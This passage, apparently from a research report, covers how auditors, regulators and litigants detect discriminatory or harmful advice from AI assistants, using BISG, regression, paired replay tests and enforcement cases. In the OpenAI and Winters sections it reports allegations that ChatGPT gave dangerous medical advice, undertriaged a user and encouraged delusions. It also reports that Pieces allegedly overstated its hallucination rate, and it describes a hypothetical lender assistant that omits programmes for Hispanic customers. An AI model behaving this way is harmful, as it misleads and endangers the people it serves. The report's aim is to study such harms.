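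Regulators have relied on these estimates. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) reports that the CFPB used BISG to examine the markups that car dealers added to loans, which led to substantial fines for some lenders. Car lenders immediately criticised the method. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that federal examination guidelines also treat estimated gaps as a possible sign of disparate treatment, so the method is still useful now that Regulation B excludes disparate impact.

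The method does not work if customers chat with the assistant anonymously, because the auditor has no surname or address to use. The auditor would have to rely on replay, or on the minority of chats that lead to an application.

### Regression and the choice of controls

Once each customer has a recorded or estimated group, the auditor can use regression to compare outcomes while holding other differences constant. A simple version is

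outcome = a + b × group + c × controls + error

The outcome might be the interest rate the customer eventually paid, or whether the assistant mentioned the programme. The number b is the gap in that outcome between customers with the same values for the controls.

Most of the argument is about which controls to include. The law compares customers who are "similarly situated", and a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, criticised the CFPB's paper on BISG for leaving open who fits that description. Some controls, such as eligibility for the programme, are easy to agree on. An auditor who ignores eligibility will find a gap whenever one group contains more existing homeowners.

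Other controls can hide the problem. The 12-point gap in the invented replay example could come from figures like these.

| | White customers | Hispanic customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who typed "first-time buyer" | 60% | 40% |
| Heard about the programme after typing it | 85% | 82% |
| Heard about the programme without typing it | 40% | 37% |
| Heard about the programme overall | 67% | 55% |

If the auditor controls for the phrase, the gap falls from 12 points to 3. The lender would say 3 points is the right figure, because it compares people who typed the same thing. That is a good argument against a disparate-treatment claim. In a disparate-impact claim, though, the assistant's reliance on the phrase is the policy in dispute, so controlling for it would remove the harm the claimant is trying to measure. The auditor should report both figures and explain which claim each one fits.

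The type of loan raises a similar problem. If the assistant steers Hispanic customers towards a more expensive kind of loan, comparing only people with the same kind of loan will hide the steering. A lender could pass that comparison while charging Hispanic customers more overall.

### The insurance commissioners' questionnaire

Insurance regulators are developing a standard way to ask companies about AI. In March 2026, twelve US states began testing a questionnaire from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. According to minutes from that month (NAIC, 2026), most of the states chose between one and ten insurers, and two chose more. Some states used the questions in formal examinations, while others sent them as a separate enquiry.

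The draft that the NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August, under the new name AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, has four parts.

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area of its business, including customer service |
| B | Its rules for managing AI, including how it tracks complaints about AI systems |
| C | For each high-risk model, the version, how and when the insurer last tested it, and any action by regulators |
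| D | The data each model uses, such as income, location, age, sex or race |

Part C covers testing for unfair discrimination, so it is the most useful part for an investigator. But the draft doesn't ask for conversation logs, so a commissioner could learn that an insurer tests its chatbot without seeing any of the chatbot's answers. The insurer also decides what counts as high risk. It could reasonably class a chatbot that only explains policies as low risk, even if some customers regularly get worse explanations.

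Regulators may see chatbots as a smaller concern. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada compared a chatbot that misleads customers with an AI agent that deletes an insurer's claims data. He called the chatbot's mistake "fundamentally correctable" because an employee could step in with the right information. That is true of an obvious error, but nobody would step in to correct an answer like Rosa's, because every sentence in it is accurate.

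The insurers' answers will mostly stay confidential because states plan to protect them using their examination powers. However, lawyers writing on Mondaq warned insurers not to assume that this protection applies automatically. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry groups had criticised the project heavily before it began. The NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting.

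States can add their own questions, so a commissioner could ask for a sample of logs or a replay test. California may go further than the shared questionnaire. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and inviting public comment.

### Utah's conditions for AI that renews prescriptions

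A regulator can also require records before an assistant reaches customers at full scale. Utah does this for companies whose AI renews prescriptions, in agreements that relax some of the state's usual rules. The Utah Department of Commerce describes three stages for one of them, Legion Health:

- A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time.
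- Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and must agree more than 99% of the time.
- After that, physicians check a random sample every month.

Legion must also send the state monthly reports on how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients. A second company, Doctronic, has similar terms. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of later ones.

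In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's programme despite these safeguards, arguing that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

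The staged review is a good way to catch frequent errors, but an overall agreement rate can hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests. If 25 of those patients were Black and all four disagreements concerned them, physicians would have disagreed with the AI in 16% of Black patients' cases and none of the others. Utah's list of items for the monthly reports doesn't include a breakdown by race, sex or age. Adding one would be easy, though it would take far more than 250 cases to tell a real gap from chance.

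Utah's approach would suit a lender's assistant too. A regulator could require the lender to keep the full text of each conversation, replay a sample every month under different names, and report how often the assistant told each group about the programmes that group qualified for.

### Customers who disappear from the records

Logs show what the assistant did more reliably than why a customer left. Someone who closes the chat after one reply may have got what she needed, or may have given up because the answer confused her. If one group gives up more often, an auditor who studies only completed conversations will miss the difference.

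Suppose 1,000 eligible customers from each of two groups open a chat, and the assistant mentions the cheaper programme only in its second reply. After the first reply, 150 people in the first group and 300 in the second leave. The assistant tells 80% of the remaining customers in each group about the programme, so the groups look identical if the auditor counts only those who stayed. Of everyone who opened a chat, however, 68% of the first group and 56% of the second heard about it. The auditor should therefore include everyone who opened a chat, and the lender should contact a sample of the people who left to ask why.

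Records of later applications have the same weakness. The lender can see what Rosa paid if she takes its more expensive loan, but if she decides she can't afford a house or borrows elsewhere, its records show only that she never applied. She won't complain either, because she doesn't know she has a reason to. People who avoid the chat, perhaps because an earlier answer was useless or because they aren't confident writing in English, leave no conversations to examine. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the assistant's users with the lender's other customers and survey those who don't use it.

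## Enforcement cases and the evidence behind them

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a public case alleging that an assistant built on a language model gave customers worse advice because of a protected characteristic. The existing cases resemble Rosa's situation only in part. They concern loan decisions, insurance claims, tenant screening, hiring, advertising and promises of safety.

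No court in these cases has decided whether a company's software discriminated. Several cases ended in settlements, in which the company paid money or changed its practices and nobody proved the allegations. Most rulings in the other cases were on whether to dismiss the case at the start, when the judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

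### Earnest and the duty to test

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to end an investigation into how it approved and priced loans. The state described this as a case about AI in its announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). At least one of the models was a scorecard for people refinancing student loans, which was much simpler than a language model and used variables and weights that Earnest's staff had chosen.

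The allegations appear in Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the case. They draw heavily on the company's own policies and internal messages, which outsiders could not have seen. The state alleged that:

- until September 2017, the refinancing score included the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones
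- until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone who did not have at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay
- until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendations, with no written policy on when to do so
- when a menu of reasons for rejection didn't include the real one, staff chose another, so some applicants received a false explanation

The most useful allegation for someone investigating an assistant is that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The attorney general treated the lack of reasonable precautions, including testing, as an unfair or deceptive practice under state consumer law. On that theory, the state could win by showing that a lender had not checked for a gap, without first measuring one. Earnest's policy also required someone to certify to its compliance officer that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending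 rules, but according to the state, the officer never received any certificates.

Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The agreement doesn't give approval rates by race, so nobody outside the case can tell how large any gap was. The claim about college default rates relied partly on reading ECOA to cover disparate impact, a reading that federal agencies have since rejected. The claim about missing precautions relied on state law, so a state could still bring a similar claim against a lender that had never tested its assistant.

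#### The testing that Massachusetts now requires

Earnest must test its lending models and automatic rejection rules every year. It must also list the events that trigger an extra test, which may include a new or updated model or a credible complaint from an employee. For each model, it must record the training data, the settings, the dates it was used and the test results. It must keep records of its lending decisions for four years; Regulation B generally requires 25 months. The attorney general can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers.

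These terms would work well for an assistant. The extra tests after an update would be especially useful, because a deployer may change its assistant's model or instructions several times a year. Records of when each version was in use would also help an auditor restore the one that answered Rosa. But the terms cover only software that helps approve or price loans, so Earnest could add a chatbot that explains loans without having to test it.

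The agreement also doesn't specify a statistical method or how large a gap Earnest may tolerate. An annual test of 50 applications could seem adequate to a careless reader yet detect almost nothing. A regulator writing similar terms for an AI assistant should specify the smallest difference the test must be able to detect.

### The State Farm survey

Massachusetts could demand Earnest's files, but the plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm* had to begin their case without State Farm's. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer in December 2022, and Riian Wynn joined her the following year. They allege that State Farm uses software to separate simple claims, which it pays quickly, from complex or potentially fraudulent ones, and that this software subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny.

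The plaintiffs had no access to the software, so their lawyers relied on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states. NYU School of Law, whose race and law centre represents the plaintiffs, describes the case as the first of its kind to use data on a specific insurer. The centre's director, Deborah Archer, said the survey had shown them there was a problem, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

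The percentages below come from the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023). The last column is a rough calculation from those percentages and the size of each group.

| What customers reported | White | Black | Gap, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | 9 points (1 to 17) |
| State Farm asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% | 18 points (9 to 27) |
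| The claim took three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | 9 points (0 to 18) |

The paperwork gap is the strongest evidence, and the only one of the three that would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The plaintiffs call the gap in contacts significant because chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

The survey can't show why the gaps exist. People may misremember how long a claim took, and Black customers may have had different kinds of damage. Readers can't tell from the complaint whether anyone adjusted for such differences. Even if the gaps are real, they could come from State Farm's employees rather than its software.

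Wynn's own experience helps to rule out some of these explanations because it comes close to a paired test. A storm blew the roof membrane off her townhouse and three attached ones. A white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, had similar damage and filed a claim on the same day. Wynn alleges that her claim took about three months longer, required more documents and inspections, and paid for less of the repair. The two claims are well matched on weather, building and insurer, but they are only one pair.

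The plaintiffs relied on public statements to connect the gaps to software. Duck Creek, which sells a program that determines how much attention a claim needs, had named State Farm as one of its largest customers. A State Farm executive had said that home claims flow through Salesforce's platform. The plaintiffs inferred that State Farm used these or similar tools to sort claims, but had no direct proof.

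#### What the court accepted and rejected

Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on State Farm's motion to dismiss in September 2023 and gave her reasons in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023).

| Question | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does handling an insurance claim count as a service connected with housing? | Accepted | Lenders require home insurance, and it remains a service after the customer moves in |
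| Did State Farm make the homes "unavailable"? | Rejected | Neither woman adequately alleged that State Farm's conduct forced her out |
| Is home insurance "financial assistance" for housing? | Rejected | The Seventh Circuit had already held that it is not |
| Did the plaintiffs adequately allege disparate impact? | Accepted | They alleged a gap, a policy and a plausible link between the two |
| Does state insurance law block the claim? | Not at this stage | State Farm had not shown a conflict with Illinois law |
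| Could Huskey ask for an order changing State Farm's practices? | Rejected | She was no longer a customer |

State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for anything except race. Judge Kendall replied that the plaintiffs needed to show only a plausible gap at this stage, not an "airtight" one. She accepted that the decision to automate claims was a specific enough policy. She also accepted the link to race, partly because the plaintiffs had explained how fraud-detection software can learn bias.

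The ruling shows that a survey and a reasonable theory about hidden software can get a case past its first stage, but not that the survey was sound or the software was biased. Other courts may require more, since the claim about housing services depends partly on Seventh Circuit precedent.

#### Where the case stands

The next stage has been much harder for the plaintiffs. In February 2024, another judge, Sunil Harjani, limited the first round of evidence-gathering to any tools State Farm uses to sort claims. He wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The plaintiffs would have to wait until a second round for data on all customers' claims, which could confirm or refute the survey. The order appears in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

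The plaintiffs also demanded documents from seven outside companies, including Duck Creek and Salesforce, but the court put these demands on hold. In January 2025, it granted State Farm a protective order that it could change later, and denied most of the plaintiffs' request to compel more evidence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025).

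According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the two sides were still gathering evidence on 19 February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued. The court had not approved a class action or decided whether State Farm treated Black customers worse.

Plaintiffs can sometimes obtain a company's documents through the courts. A federal magistrate judge in Minnesota ordered a health insurer to produce documents within 21 days in a case about AI that allegedly denies elderly patients necessary care (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs in that case allege a 90% error rate, not a difference between groups.

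#### Surveying an assistant's customers

Lawyers could survey the customers of a lender's assistant in the same way, but would need to ask different questions. State Farm's customers knew how long they had waited and whether they had sent extra documents. Rosa doesn't know that the assistant left anything out, so asking her whether she received good advice would reveal little. Lawyers would have to ask whether she had owned a home before and whether the assistant mentioned the first-time buyers' programme. Ideally, they would also ask her to share the conversation.

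A survey as large as the one in *Huskey* would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the 12-point gap in the hypothetical lender's logs. It would almost certainly miss the 3-point effect of changing only the name, so the lawyers would need a paired test to detect it.

An AI assistant is easier to investigate than State Farm's alleged software because customers talk to it directly. A tester can establish that it exists without a court order and run experiments on it before filing a lawsuit.

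### Health cases about accuracy and safety

The health cases are closer to advice, but they concern whether a product worked as well as its maker claimed, not whether it worked worse for some patients than for others.

#### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the tool almost never made up something dangerous. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals, in breach of the state's consumer protection law.

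Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any such accuracy figure in its marketing, or have an independent auditor support the figure. It must also warn hospitals about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the advertised rate was false.

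A rate that low is very hard to prove. If the company checked 300,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Even a correct average could hide errors concentrated in one group of patients, as Utah's agreement rates could.

#### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text, but each filed in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, especially for children.

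The harms the states allege include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. They also mention poor tax advice. They cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers. The cases are at an early stage, so these remain allegations.

Florida had filed a similar suit in June, also alleging dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Its evidence includes logs of users' conversations with ChatGPT, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state is suing under consumer protection law, product liability law and other injury law.

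Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, gives a more specific example of alleged undertriage. A man named Scott asked ChatGPT whether he should go to hospital about tenderness in his groin and odd twinges elsewhere. GPT-4o allegedly told him the tenderness was "not something dangerous", and he had a medical emergency hours later. The plaintiff has to show that the advice was bad and caused harm, but does not have to show that someone else got better advice.

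That limits how much these cases would help Rosa. If an assistant gave the same dangerous answer to every man and woman who described Scott's symptoms, the states' theory could still succeed, but a discrimination claim would fail. If the assistant undertriaged only women, its maker's general safety claims might be misleading, but the state would need paired tests or patient records to find the pattern.

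Advertising fairness could make it much easier for a state to bring a deception case against a deployer over unequal advice. If a lender promised that its assistant tells every customer about every programme they qualify for, and its own tests showed that Hispanic customers heard about fewer, the state could compare the promise with the tests without having to prove why the gap existed. *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that state attorneys general increasingly apply ordinary consumer law to AI products, so more such cases seem likely.

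### When another company supplies the software

A lender that bought its model or whole assistant may blame the supplier for a bad answer, and the supplier may reply that it never dealt with the customer. Three cases from housing and employment suggest that the supplier's defense doesn't always work.

#### SafeRent's tenant scores

SafeRent scores rental applicants, and landlords use the scores to help choose tenants. In a 2022 Massachusetts lawsuit, Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers alleged that the scores had a disparate impact. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*, the renters argued that the scores counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the government vouchers that made these tenants more likely to pay.

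The plaintiffs could make this argument without the scoring formula. They identified what the score included and omitted, then explained why both choices would hurt Black and Hispanic renters more.

The Justice Department told the court that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies as well as landlords, and in July 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claims under that Act. SafeRent settled the following year for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation validated the score. The ruling supports suing companies that supply screening tools, but because the case settled, the court never decided the disparate-impact claim.

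A supplier that sells lenders a finished mortgage assistant, including the rules for which programmes to mention, would be in a similar position to SafeRent. A company that sells only a general-purpose model has a better defence, because the lender writes the instructions that shape the advice.

#### Workday's hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* tests how far a supplier's responsibility extends in employment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

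In a 2024 ruling, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

On 22 June 2026, the judge extended the case in two ways, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, 2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that the software rejects disabled people by responding to indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants only because the plaintiffs had not followed the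 right procedure to add it.

Workday denies the allegations. It maintains that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and nobody has yet proved otherwise.

The claim about indirect signs matters for assistants because customers often mention such signs. Someone who tells a lender's assistant that they spent two years out of work may have been ill. If the assistant then stops suggesting mortgages, an auditor could remove that sentence and rerun the conversation to test whether the employment gap caused the change. The agency argument is harder to apply to assistants, because an assistant that leaves out a loan programme has only influenced a decision, while an employer that lets software reject candidates has delegated the decision to it.

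#### Meta's housing advertisements

The US government's 2022 settlement with Meta is the best precedent for setting a numerical standard. It also resembles Rosa's case, because people who never see a housing ad don't know what they missed.

In 2016, ProPublica reporters used Facebook as any advertiser could and bought a housing advertisement that excluded people whom Facebook had associated with Black, Hispanic or Asian American interests. In a later complaint, the government alleged that Meta's own software also used race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide which users within an advertiser's chosen audience would see housing advertisements. The government claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act.

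Meta settled without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and dropped a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone in the audience the advertiser selected.

By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% for sex in nearly 92% of the covered housing advertisements, and no more than 10% for estimated race and ethnicity in 81% of them. An independent reviewer checked the results, and a court supervised the agreement until June 2026.

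A regulator could write a similar rule for a lender's assistant by comparing the customers it tells about a programme with those who qualify for it. Unlike Earnest's agreement, the rule would define how large a gap counts as failure. But a limit of 10 percentage points would be lenient when missing the programme can cost a customer so much.

### The nearest cases to Rosa's

Some complaints about unequal advice may not be public, because bank examiners keep their findings confidential and many financial companies' contracts send disputes to private arbitration. But each public case lacks at least one part of Rosa's claim.

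| Case | Source of the alleged problem | What customers or applicants allegedly received | Unequal treatment by a protected characteristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BancorpSouth | Mostly human staff | Worse mortgage information, denials and higher prices | Yes |
| Earnest | Scoring models, rejection rules and staff | Denials and worse loan terms | Yes |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Software that sorts insurance claims | Slower and more demanding service | Yes |
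| *Mobley v. Workday* | Software that screens job applicants | Rejections | Yes |
| State suits against OpenAI | A language-model assistant | Dangerous advice, among other harms | No |

BancorpSouth is the closest in what customers heard, but the unequal answers came from loan officers and served only as supporting evidence.

Among the cases about software, *Huskey* is the closest to the problem of an assistant giving some customers worse advice. The plaintiffs complain about the quality of service that existing customers received, not just about who was turned away, and they built their case from outside the company. The main weakness of their case is the link between the gap in service they found and the software they suspect of causing it.

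A person suing over an assistant's advice could show that link by surveying customers and then running a paired test, but they would still need standing and the lender's own records.
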